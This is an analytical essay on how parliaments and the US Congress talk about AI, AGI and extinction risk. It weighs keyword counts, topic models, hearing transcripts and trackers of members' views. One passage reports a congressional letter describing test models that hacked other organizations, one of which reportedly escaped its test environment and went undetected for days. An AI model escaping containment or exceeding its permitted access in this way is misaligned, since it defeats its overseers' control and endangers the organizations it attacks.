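Counting by session stops one enthusiast from inflating the total, but the total can't exceed the number of sessions. A chamber that sits 150 days a year might discuss AI on 30 of them in the first year and 120 in the second, quadrupling the count. If members discuss AI every day in the third year, in five times as many speeches as in the second, the count rises by only a quarter, to the maximum of 150. The actual count grew 21 percent in 2024, slower than the average of about 32 percent a year since 2016. Interest may have been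 levelling off, or legislators may have been talking about AI more in sessions that already counted.

The search also misses members who say only "AI" or "ChatGPT". If ChatGPT made "AI" so familiar that members stopped spelling it out, the count understates the rise after 2022.

The next edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), has no count of this kind. It instead counts the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI: 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The sevenfold increase between 2022 and 2023 is the sharpest break in the AI Index figures, and the report calls the faster growth after 2022 "consistent with" the arrival of generative AI. The number of witnesses depends on how many hearings committee chairs schedule and how many people they invite, so it is a fair measure of the committees' interest in AI but not of how much members talk about it.

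Witnesses also came more often from companies, which supplied 13 percent of them in the Congress of 2017 and 2018 and 37 percent in 2025, while the government's share fell from 35 to 10 percent. The report calls industry the largest group, although "other", which includes nonprofits, has 38 percent. The report sorts the witnesses into twelve subject areas, led by general AI governance with 113 and national security with 74. None of the twelve is AGI or extinction, and testimony on either is probably counted under general governance.

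### The consensus before ChatGPT

To tell whether a rise in mentions reflects new points or more people making familiar ones, we need to know what legislators said before ChatGPT. Frans af Malmborg, a social scientist, studied this for the EU, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland in a doctoral thesis whose coverage ends before ChatGPT's release. According to the University of Agder's summary of the thesis, *Hardly any politicians ask critical questions about artificial intelligence* (2025), he found that politicians of every party and country wanted more AI, and that almost none asked critical questions about it.

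Af Malmborg read the debates of the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, from 2016 to 2022 and found little disagreement between the parties. In one example, a liberal argued that AI creates growth, and an environmentalist argued that it could give workers more free time. Their values differed, but both wanted the technology. Hardly anyone raised privacy, labour rights or the climate. Extinction presumably came up even less, though af Malmborg's examples of what was missing are all closer to everyday politics.

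He traces the consensus to Brussels, where the prevailing story was that Europe had fallen behind the United States and China and must invest heavily to catch up. In the university's summary, he describes most Nordic AI policy as a copy of the EU's. He is more cautious in an article with a colleague, *Discursive framing and organizational venues* (af Malmborg and Trondal). They found EU language throughout Nordic public documents, but the countries adopted it to different degrees, depending on how their governments are organized.

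Af Malmborg acknowledges that more critical voices have appeared since 2022. That is an observation and not a measurement, because his material stops there.

### What four legislatures said afterwards

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of speeches before and after ChatGPT's release. It uses transcripts from 2014 to 2024 from the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly to identify the issues that speakers connected with AI.

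*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) used BERTopic, a program that finds topics without a list of search words. BERTopic converts each text into a series of numbers that represents its meaning, groups texts with similar numbers, and lists the words that set each group apart. Two coders then independently sorted the results into interpretable themes.

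AI discussion rose in all four legislatures after ChatGPT's release, and concerns about ethics and regulation accounted for most of the rise. Priorities differed by legislature. Members of Congress emphasized defence, perhaps partly because the defence bill brings military technology up for debate every year. Singapore's members connected AI with economic innovation and worker training, while the European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. Swiss members said comparatively little, mostly about regulation.

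Suter and colleagues call the rise "a steep surge". In the version they presented at a conference two months earlier, they called it "a considerable increase". Readers can't tell from either phrase whether talk of AI doubled or grew tenfold. The difference matters most for Switzerland, where a few extra debates could produce a steep rise from a low base.

Neither AGI nor extinction is among the priorities they name. So neither was a leading theme in any of the four legislatures, but some members may still have raised them. BERTopic forms a topic only when enough texts resemble each other, and in its usual configuration it sets aside texts that fit no group. A few dozen speeches about extinction, spread over ten years and four legislatures, might never form their own group. Many would be grouped with speeches on regulation, because members who fear extinction usually ask for laws to prevent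 it.

### More talk, same stories

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the European Parliament's narratives about AI stayed largely the same from 2020 to 2024, and that even ChatGPT had little effect on them. Their finding seems to contradict Suter and colleagues. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes Goldmann and Plümer's study. This CAIS is a German institute for internet research, not the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement.

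A narrative in this sense is a story with characters and a moral. In the Parliament's narrative, the characters are mostly heroes and beneficiaries, and the moral is that politics can govern AI effectively if Europe regulates it together. The Parliament tells this story about both police surveillance and competition with other world powers. It is largely the optimistic story that af Malmborg found before ChatGPT, but with more confidence in regulation.

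Both findings can be true, partly because they come from different material. Suter and colleagues used speeches, while Goldmann and Plümer used parliamentary documents, which may well change more slowly if several parties have to agree on the wording. The two teams also looked for different things. A member can change the issue, from AI in industry to AI in schools, and keep the same hero (the European legislator) and the same moral.

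The main reason, though, is that either the volume of talk or its composition can change enormously while the other hardly changes. The following figures are invented.

| Main message of the speech | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good rules will make AI safe | 120 (60%) | 590 (59%) |
| AI will bring growth | 70 (35%) | 340 (34%) |
| AI is harming people now | 9 (4.5%) | 50 (5%) |
| AI could cause extinction | 1 (0.5%) | 20 (2%) |
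| All AI speeches | 200 | 1,000 |

Parliamentary talk of AI has grown fivefold since ChatGPT, and speeches about extinction have grown twentyfold. The shares of the two largest narratives have each fallen by only one percentage point. Extinction is such a small subject that speeches about it could multiply without changing the overall picture, so a finding that narratives are stable is poor evidence about it.

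The European Parliament also had a particular reason to keep its existing narrative about AI. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in 2021, so members were already working on it when ChatGPT appeared. They could treat chatbots as one more thing for the law to cover. A legislature without such a bill was freer to change its narrative, which is one reason not to assume that Goldmann and Plümer's result holds elsewhere.

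### Did politicians follow other people?

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) argue that academics led the debate on AI in Sweden and politicians were relatively silent. Their evidence is opinion articles in leading newspapers, not speeches in the Riksdag. They searched a press archive for articles from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 that mentioned AI. After reading them, they kept the 74 (23 percent) that were really about it.

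Three academics (an economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist) divided the articles among themselves and recorded whether the core argument of each concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Short-term risks were concrete problems such as racial bias in facial recognition. Long-term risks were hypothetical scenarios and threats to humanity's existence, so this is one of the few studies that separate these fears from other worries about AI.

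The number of articles rose markedly from January 2023, but most of the increase concerned short-term risks. Over the whole period, only 11 of the 74 articles were about long-term risk. Academics wrote eight of these, industry authors wrote one, and mixed teams from both wrote two. Politicians wrote 14 articles, none of them about long-term risk. (The breakdown by type of risk lists only 12 articles by politicians, so two seem to be in the wrong column.) Computer scientists also wrote none about long-term risk, while one mathematician wrote four of the 11.

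The result fits the idea that politicians came late to the subject, but the sample is small. Even if politicians were as likely as everyone else to write about long-term risk, there would be roughly a one in ten chance of finding no such article among 14. The result may also reflect the choices of newspaper editors, who may prefer to print a professor's article on AI and a politician's on taxes, whatever each would like to write about.

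Academics wrote most of the articles, but this also does not show that politicians followed them. To show that, a researcher would have to find that arguments regularly appear in the newspapers some weeks before members repeat them in parliament, and Bruinsma and colleagues did not compare dates in this way. They cite earlier research showing that Swedish voters took their opinions on computers and robots from the parties in the 1980s and 1990s, which gives some reason to expect a different pattern.

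### How much of the rise is due to ChatGPT?

Studies that count AI talk compare the periods before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and mentions usually rise after that date. This alone doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the rise, because mentions were already growing and several other events followed within sixteen months of the release.

| Event | Date | Where the effect should be clearest |
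|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | Talk of AI in general, in all parliaments |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4, a stronger model | March 2023 | The same |
| Open letter calls for a six-month pause in developing the largest models | March 2023 | Talk of pausing or losing control |
| Researchers and executives sign the extinction statement | May 2023 | Talk of extinction |
| Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | November 2023 | British talk of safety |
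| European Parliament passes the AI Act | March 2024 | European talk of regulation |

The AI Index figures are annual, so they can't separate the effects of these events. ChatGPT was public for only the last month of 2022, and four of the other events fall in 2023, so a jump between the two years would fit any of them equally well.

Statisticians would approach the problem with an interrupted time series. The researcher measures AI's share of all speech every month for several years, and fits a line that may break at the release:

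share in month t = a + b × t + c × after + d × months since release + error

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the monthly growth before ChatGPT. The variable *after* is 0 until the release and 1 from then on, so *c* is the sudden jump at the release. The number of months since the release is also set to 0 before it, so *d* is the change in monthly growth.

For example, suppose AI takes up 0.50 percent of all speech in November 2022, after growing by 0.01 percentage points a month, and 1.22 percent a year later. Simply comparing the two months would mean attributing the whole 0.72-point rise to ChatGPT. But the old trend would have added 0.12 points anyway, so the model's estimate for whatever happened at the release is only 0.60 points.

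To separate all six events, the researcher would add another jump and another change in growth for each. The model would then have fourteen coefficients to estimate, but there are only sixteen months between ChatGPT's release and the vote on the AI Act, and some of those months have almost no data because the parliament was in recess. GPT-4 and the pause letter share a month, so the researcher can't separate their effects with monthly data, however long the series is. Weekly data could help a little, but many members respond only when they next get a chance to speak, which may be long after the event.

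The records and the classifier must also stay the same throughout the period. The model has to allow for one debate leading to another the following month, because treating the months as independent makes the estimates look more certain than they are. Repeating the analysis with false dates, such as November 2019 and November 2020, is a useful check. If jumps appear at those dates too, the 2022 jump is weaker evidence that ChatGPT changed how parliaments talk about AI.

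Comparing parliaments does more to identify the cause than adding terms to an equation. Suter and colleagues found that talk of AI rose in both Brussels and Singapore. The AI Act can explain a rise in Brussels, but hardly one in Singapore, which favours a cause that reached everyone, such as ChatGPT and the news coverage that followed. Within a single parliament, talk of AI can be compared with talk of other subjects. If talk of quantum computing rose just as much in the same months, members may simply have become more interested in technology.

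A new Congress met in January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's release, with new members and a Republican majority in the House in place of a Democratic one. New committee chairs choose new subjects for hearings, so the change in who invited witnesses could explain some of the sevenfold rise from 18 witnesses to 131, though it would be surprising if it explained most of it.

It is also unclear whether the later events were causes separate from ChatGPT. Without the chatbot's success, the pause letter and the extinction statement would have attracted far less attention, and Britain might not have held its summit. If so, their effects are partly effects of ChatGPT, and a model that subtracts them will understate its importance. The AI Act differs because the Commission proposed it before ChatGPT's release. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to ask what followed from ChatGPT in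 total, including the letters and summits it helped bring about, or what the product did by itself. The first question is easier to answer and probably more interesting.

The equation is of little use for studying speeches about extinction. If a parliament had one or two such speeches in the five years before ChatGPT, there is no trend to extend, and a handful in June 2023 will look like an enormous break. It is better to read the speeches and record what each speaker cites. A member who quotes the words "risk of extinction from AI" is almost certainly responding to the statement of May 2023, and one who describes asking ChatGPT to write a speech is responding to the product. Many speakers cite nothing, and others may cite whatever was in the news that week instead of what first worried them. Even so, researchers would learn more about the causes of extinction talk from coding a few dozen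 speeches this way than from any regression on general mentions of AI.

The risk of attributing too much to ChatGPT grows with the length of the series. Talk of AI and work kept growing between 2023 and 2026 in the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, and attention to AI risk surged in Washington in September 2026. In a model whose only break is in November 2022, both would count as delayed effects of ChatGPT, even though the surge in Washington came almost four years after its release.

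## What has the US Congress said on the record about AGI and extinction?

Nobody appears to have published a year-by-year count of "AGI", "superintelligence" or "existential risk" in the Congressional Record or hearing transcripts. The available sources are general counts of AI talk in Congress, one close study of six Senate hearings, and the speeches and transcripts themselves. These sources show who has used such language and how, but not how much more common it is now than in 2022.

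A lack of searchable text can't be the reason. Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, ran the entire Record through software to find speeches drafted with AI. Anyone could also repeat McKinsey's searches for *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) with other words, since the Record's website goes back to 1995. But the count would be too low. McKinsey put its terms in quotation marks and didn't use the option that finds variants of a word, so the same search for "superintelligence" would miss "superintelligent". The searches also covered only the Record, and much of what Congress has said about AGI is in committee hearings. *What Washington Says About AGI* rates individual members, but it uses public statements of every kind rather than the official record.

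The closest thing to a count of such mentions in hearings is a commentator's remark. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, TheZvi reported "zero" mentions of existential risks and almost none of catastrophic risks at a Senate hearing in May 2025. This is one observer's tally of one hearing, without a list of search terms, and a House hearing the next month went very differently.

### The "Oversight of AI" hearings

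The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026) analysed all six in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, covering 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach marked passages of one to six lines, usually about three, and grouped them into themes while writing memos on which understandings of AI the participants shared.

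The analysis found three ideas: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies serve the nation's values by building it. Industry witnesses usually introduced these ideas, and senators often repeated them without the hedges. At the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems couldn't yet. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

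None of the three themes is about AGI or extinction. Leach discusses AGI mainly as background, describing it as a loosely defined goal that companies use to justify collecting ever more data. Some of the quoted testimony also refers to AGI without using the term. The computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated the cash value of success at $14 quadrillion or more, and Leach added in brackets that he meant success in building AGI. Blumenthal thought that "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away. Neither man said "AGI" or "superintelligence" in these quotations, so a search for those terms would miss their words.

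Extinction did come up, even though it is missing from the themes. Blumenthal opened the second hearing by warning of "potentially even human extinction", which he called an existential threat that many experts had mentioned. At the same hearing he said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach classifies that remark under inevitability, while a keyword count would classify the opening under extinction. Both labels are right, and they are more informative together because they show that a senator took the danger seriously but dismissed the remedy some of the experts had proposed.

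Leach looked for beliefs that industry and senators share, guided by theories of how powerful groups shape what others want, so warnings of catastrophe were less likely to form a separate theme. The paper also gives representative quotations instead of frequencies, so readers can't tell whether talk of benefits filled half of the 15 hours or a tenth. Its claim that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented industry is also doubtful. According to the text, ten of the sixteen participants were industry representatives, but the appendix lists 21 people. It labels eight as tech industry, two as formerly tech industry and three as partly tech industry, including Yoshua Bengio, who signed the open letter calling for a pause.

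Other members have mentioned existential risk as a view that other people hold. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a House Science Committee hearing, a member says that "some have even posited existential risks to the very nature of our society". A threat to the nature of society need not mean extinction.

### The China committee's hearing, word by word

On 25 June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held a hearing on AI. The newsletter Transformer called it "very AGI-pilled", meaning full of people who take AGI seriously. Its article *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the members showed an awareness that would have been unthinkable months earlier. Readers can check this against the official transcript, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

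| Term | Said by members | Said by witnesses | First to say it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 9 | 2 | Raja Krishnamoorthi, member |
| Superintelligence | 2 | 3 | Mark Beall, witness |
| ASI | 3 | 2 | Mark Beall, witness |
| Existential | 2 | 0 | Jill Tokuda, member |
| Loss of control | 1 | 1 | Mark Beall, witness |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | Nobody |

A member brought up AGI before any witness had spoken, while a witness brought up superintelligence. All the witness mentions in the table are from Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The other two witnesses, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, used none of the terms. Clark instead referred to "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre and expected by late 2026 or early 2027. A search for AGI and related terms therefore finds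 nothing from Clark, the only witness whose company was trying to build something of the kind.

The 11 mentions of "AGI" come from four people, in six speech turns. Three of the four are members, out of 14 members who spoke. Two of the six turns come from one opening statement by Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat. The transcript repeats his name after every poster and video he shows, so software that splits the text at speakers' names will count each part as a separate turn.

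One of the videos was a scene from the film *The Matrix*. The transcript records it only as "Video shown", so a count can include Krishnamoorthi's explanation but not the film's dialogue. He described the last of humankind fighting an AI army that had "broken loose from human control", and called the army a form of AGI. Members of Congress will seldom describe anything closer to extinction, but of the search terms "AGI", "extinction", "existential" and "loss of control", only "AGI" finds the passage.

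An annotator would also have trouble with the passage. Krishnamoorthi went straight on to China's push to dominate AGI, which he said would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". By then the danger had changed from a rogue machine to a Chinese one, or possibly to both. The codebook would need a rule for such shifts, and another for whether showing a film scene counts as asserting a risk.

He then announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. The title accounts for one of the 11 mentions but doesn't affect the count of speech turns, because he says "AGI" twice more in the same turn. Titles distort the count of mentions more once a bill has been introduced, because the count rises whenever someone lists, cites or reads out the bill's name, even if that person opposes the bill or has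 no opinion about AGI. But deleting all titles would ignore the fact that a member who proposes a law on AGI has gone further than one who merely mentions it.

Members also repeat what witnesses tell them. Tokuda told Beall that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence is one of the largest existential threats. Beall never said "existential" aloud. She may have found the word in his written statement, but the transcript has only a placeholder for it. A keyword count correctly attributes the word to Tokuda, but it can't show that she was reporting what she took to be his view.

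Claims can also change when people repeat them. Beall called the smuggling of AI chips "perhaps one of the most critical national security issues of our time". Representative Dusty Johnson, apparently recalling that answer, told Beall that he had described "the most important national security challenge of our time". Johnson left out "perhaps" and "one of", and he seems to have meant AI as a whole rather than chip smuggling.

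A count of terms can miss agreement. Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that do their own research and act in ways people can't control. Beall replied that the danger starts when an "AGI-level system" can build its successors, and Moran said that he absolutely agreed. The count includes Beall's use of "AGI" but nothing from Moran. Conversely, Representative Ritchie Torres used both "artificial superintelligence" and "ASI", but he was arguing that the first country to get there would probably be the superpower of the century, whereas Beall had described the same race as "humanity against time".

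Transformer singled out seven members for their remarks on AGI and safety. Only three of them, Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Neal Dunn, used any of the terms in the table. The other four may not all have been talking about AGI. Ro Khanna's question about outside testing, for example, could apply to many kinds of AI. Moran's question clearly belongs in the count, but no reasonable list of nouns would have caught it. A search for the terms also turns up Torres, whom the newsletter didn't mention.

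The transcript is also hard to search by computer, because its line numbers interrupt phrases that run from one line to the next. "Artificial general intelligence" occurs twice and "artificial superintelligence" four times, each time across a line break, so software that doesn't first strip out the numbers will find neither phrase. The transcript wrongly attributes one of the witnesses' answers to Johnson, who had asked the question, and twice has "fret" where Clark must have said "threat".

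Tokuda asked the most direct question of the day about loss of control, which was whether it could give rise to an independent AGI or ASI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers, but the transcript has another placeholder in their place.

### Speeches, bills and posts in 2026

Members said a good deal more about these subjects in 2026, but often in places that a search of the Congressional Record doesn't reach.

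| Form | Example | Would a search of the Record find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Floor speech | Sanders, 25 February 2026 | Yes |
| Hearing | China committee, 25 June 2025 | No, the committee's transcript is separate |
| Roundtable | House Oversight subcommittee, 16 April 2026 | No |
| Letter | 19 members to the Speaker, 10 August 2026 | Only if a member inserts it |
| Bill | Superintelligence ban, September 2026 | The title, once a member introduces it, and sometimes the text |
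| Posts and press remarks | Reactions to warnings from Anthropic staff, September 2026 | Only if a member repeats or inserts them |

Most of Sanders's floor speech, in the Congressional Record (2026) for 25 February, is about jobs and the billionaires who stand to profit from AI. Near the beginning, he attributes the fear of losing control to "some very knowledgeable people". Much later, he says he is himself "deeply concerned about the existential threat posed by AI". A model that labelled the two passages separately would probably call the first a reported view and the second an assertion, so how often Sanders is counted, and under which label, depends on the size of the unit being labelled. He also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who told him there was a real chance of humans losing control to AI, and rejects a race with China to build "an AI that destroys the planet".

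Sanders ended his speech by promising a bill to halt the construction of new data centres. The 24 March draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) begins its findings with the standard words "Congress finds that" and then mentions experts' warnings of "catastrophic consequences". The draft came from one senator, so these were not findings Congress had made. *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a forum post about the proposal, quotes a clause that mentions "existential risks". A search for "existential risk" therefore finds the bill but misses the speech that announced it.

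At the roundtable on 16 April, Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but called for serious federal funding of AI safety research. The exchange is known from a news story that ran in Newsday and is reproduced in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026).

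No official transcript of the roundtable seems to be available. The same committee's formal hearing on AI the previous September does have one, U.S. House of Representatives' *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), so the roundtable may lack one because it was less formal. Even with a transcript, none of the usual search terms would find Crane's question. Mark Beall was one of the panellists, so including witnesses in the count could add mentions of AGI without adding a new speaker.

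In August, members of Congress wrote a letter that describes loss of control without using the term. The *Letter to Speaker Johnson Requesting AI Hearings*, from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, describes test models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked other organizations, including one that reportedly escaped its test environment and roamed the internet undetected for days. The letter warns that such an incident could lead to "a much larger catastrophe". According to MeriTalk, 19 members signed it and asked Speaker Mike Johnson to call in both companies' chief executives.

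On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed with him. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days. Solender's examples are mostly posts on X and remarks to reporters. The House had only four more days in session before the November election, so members had little opportunity to repeat any of this on the floor. A monthly count of House speeches could easily show few mentions of the risk that autumn, even though members were more alarmed than they had ever been.

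Doubts stayed off the record as well. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender, only on condition of anonymity, that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. A member who thinks extinction talk is foolish has little reason to give a speech about it, so sceptics are probably missing from the Record even more often than people who are worried.

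The bill to ban superintelligence shows that even a single event can be hard to date. Sanders announced the bill on X on 3 September, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. His office's press release that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming", but Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that he had already introduced it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September and that it still had no number. Bills receive their numbers on introduction, so a timeline based on headlines would put this one in Congress almost three weeks too early.

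Sanders defended the ban on a call with reporters, saying it was irresponsible to let companies continue if their leaders "acknowledge they are losing control". This is closer to "loss of control" than most of what he told the Senate in February, but a press call isn't part of any parliamentary record.

President Trump may have made future counts harder that same week by telling the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. If members of Congress adopt his usage, searches for "superintelligence" will also return speeches about chatbots and data centres, and the results will need as much checking as those for "AGI".

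## Which members of Congress take up these subjects, and does it follow party lines?

Because word searches miss so much of this talk, several people have instead tried to rate each member of Congress on their public statements about AI. Their trackers can give a podcast interview or a post on X as much weight as a floor speech, so a member may rate highly on AGI without ever having raised it in Congress.

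### Roe's ratings

Zephaniah Roe published one such tracker, *What Washington Says About AGI*, in January 2026, after Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a hearing. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for every member's statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they take AGI, how much they worry about existential risk, and how far competition with China drives their views. Roe compared the scores with ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress.

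Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and Roe left them out of the graphs. Some may have said nothing, and Claude may have overlooked what others said. Roe checked every quotation printed in the post and many of the rest, and found very few errors. These checks are good evidence that the quotations are real, but they don't measure how many Claude missed.

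About 20 members took AGI seriously, with no obvious split by party. The existential risk scores looked mostly like noise to Roe, except that most of the highest-scoring members were Democrats. The instructions told GPT-4o to look for fear of a risk to humanity, "not just the US", so that worry about losing to China wouldn't raise a member's score. Both parties talked about China a great deal, but the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to treat it as the only thing that matters.

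Roe also names the 21 members who take AGI seriously and comments on each. Sorting the members by those comments shows how the findings on AGI and existential risk are related.

| Worried about AI safety? | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, or mostly | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Somewhat, or maybe | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| No, or mainly concerned with winning an AI race | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 1 |

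The list has as many Republicans as Democrats, but eight Democrats are clearly worried about safety, compared with two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Nathaniel Moran. If party made no difference, a gap of eight to two in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 43. Counting the three doubtful cases as worried changes the split to nine to four, which would occur by chance about one time in 17. The evidence for a party difference is therefore fairly strong or borderline, depending on how one classifies those three members.

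Some of the printed evidence is thin. Roe gives 20 quotations for the 21 members, and only three of them name AGI. Raja Krishnamoorthi and Jill Tokuda mentioned it at the China committee's hearing, and Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, said it might be the finish line of the AI race. Roe quotes Representative Eric Burlison as saying that AI will probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, which nearly any member might say. The only printed evidence for Dan Crenshaw is a note that he recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book that Sherman held up. Roe's full dataset may well contain better evidence for both Burlison and Crenshaw.

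Other quotations are hard to put under one label. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said humankind might have been better off without discovering AI, then added that "the cat's out of the bag" and there is a race to win. Roe's comment emphasizes the race, but another reader could reasonably emphasize the regret. Sherman's meaning is much clearer. He expects new species more intelligent than people and notes that the Neanderthals fared badly after our ancestors arrived. He was already comparing engineered intelligence with the spread of nuclear weapons in 2007, so he isn't on the list because of ChatGPT.

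### From quotations to scores

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a score such as 30 or 90 can be a token too. The simplest method is to take the likeliest number. Replying to a question under *What Washington Says About AGI*, Roe described averaging the possible numbers instead:

score = sum of (each number × its probability)

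Suppose two members have said nearly the same thing. For the first, the model assigns a probability of 51 percent to 30 and 49 percent to 90. For the second, it assigns 49 percent to 30 and 51 percent to 90. Taking the most likely number would put the members 60 points apart, at 30 and 90. The probability-weighted averages are 59.4 and 60.6, which reflect the similarity of their statements much better.

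Tests on other tasks support the method. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the two approaches and found that the average consistently did better. The advantage shrinks if the model reasons in writing before it gives a score, because its probabilities then tend to concentrate on one number. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that using the probabilities usually helps, but that the best range of scores varies by model and dataset. A tracker that used a scale of 1 to 5 might therefore rank some members differently from one that used 0 to 100.

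An average of 60 also doesn't necessarily mean that the model rated a member as moderately worried, since it can reflect uncertainty between two readings, as in the example, or confidence in a score of 60. Averaging can't make up for statements that Claude didn't find. Roe calls the scores noisy, though with much more signal than noise, and thinks that repeating only the scoring step with more specific instructions could give much more useful results.

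Roe noticed that moderates seemed less worried about existential risk than members at either end of the political scale, so the dots on the graphs roughly formed a U. A reader pointed out that the U could appear even if moderates worried just as often, because Congress has so few of them. Suppose 340 of the scored members are towards either end of the scale and 40 are in the middle, and 5 percent of each group are very worried. The top of the graph would then have 17 dots at the sides and two in the middle. Comparing the share of each group that is worried would avoid this problem. Roe agreed that the explanation was reasonable and said there wasn't strong evidence for the U, but still suspected it was real.

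Roe also suggests that people who know the technology fear it, since three of the members most concerned about safety have technical backgrounds. Bill Foster used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's in machine learning at 75. But three members is a small sample, and we would also need to know how many technically trained members aren't worried. Technically trained members probably also talk about AI more than others do, so there are more remarks of theirs for Claude to find.

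### General attitudes to AI

The party difference is much clearer when the question is AI in general. Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news site NOTUS, sorted 256 members into "critical", "positive" and "mixed" in about June 2026, using their public statements and the bills they proposed. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15 percent of either party took the view that dominated in the other. (The article counts 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, which makes 255, so one member is missing from the party figures.)

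These figures don't measure views on AGI or extinction. Mathur's example of a critical statement is Senator Ron Wyden's warning about Americans' privacy, and other Democrats in the article worry about jobs, the cost of data centres and what chatbots tell children. Burlison or Nancy Mace, whom Roe lists as taking AGI seriously but caring only about the race with China, could easily count as positive in a survey like this.

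Unlike Roe, Mathur emailed every member to ask whether their label was right. Ten members gave interviews and 38 others sent statements. After these replies, Mathur took a dozen Democrats out of the critical group. With them included, close to 70 percent of Democrats would have been critical, almost the reverse of the Republican split.

Dave Min was one of those who moved. He had told a roundtable that without preparation for AI's effects "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". After the email, he sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before turning to its challenges, and Mathur reclassified him as mixed. The second label may not be more accurate, because the email told Min's office how an article was about to describe him, and a written reply to a journalist can be more guarded than a remark at a roundtable. The replies do show how members want to appear. Democratic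 staff anxiously objected to "critical", while the only Republican office to ask for a change wanted its member moved from mixed to positive.

Party positions on AI may also be quite recent. Heonuk Ha's research on AI bills in Congress found Democrats more active and more positive in promoting AI, according to a summary in *Making AI policy*, a Niskanen Center podcast on political science. Counting bills and counting public statements measure different things, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. In 2024, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations. But Seth Magaziner, a Democrat who entered the House in 2023, told NOTUS that much of the early cooperation had "ground to a halt" within three years.

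### Why 20 and 162 are not a trend

By November 2026, a new tracker counted far more concerned members. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) gave an A or a B to 162 members of the next Congress, 42 in the Senate and 120 in the House, for statements that take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Claude graded the members first. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade and changed a few, but checked the House grades less thoroughly. Chris Van Hollen has an A, partly for writing that frontier AI models "pose risks for all of humanity today". Chuck Schumer, whom Van Hollen is challenging for Senate majority leader, has a B.

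Amram and Roe measured different things, so their counts of about 20 and 162 members, ten months apart, do not show an eightfold rise.

| | Roe | Amram |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2026 | November 2026 |
| Question | Does the member take AGI seriously? | Does the member take catastrophic risk from AI seriously? |
| Threshold | "AGI-pilled" | Grade A or B |
| Sources | Web search | Research by Claude, with data from X |
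| Members | The Congress then sitting | The next Congress |
| Human checks | Quotations and a sample of scores | Nearly all Senate grades, fewer House grades |

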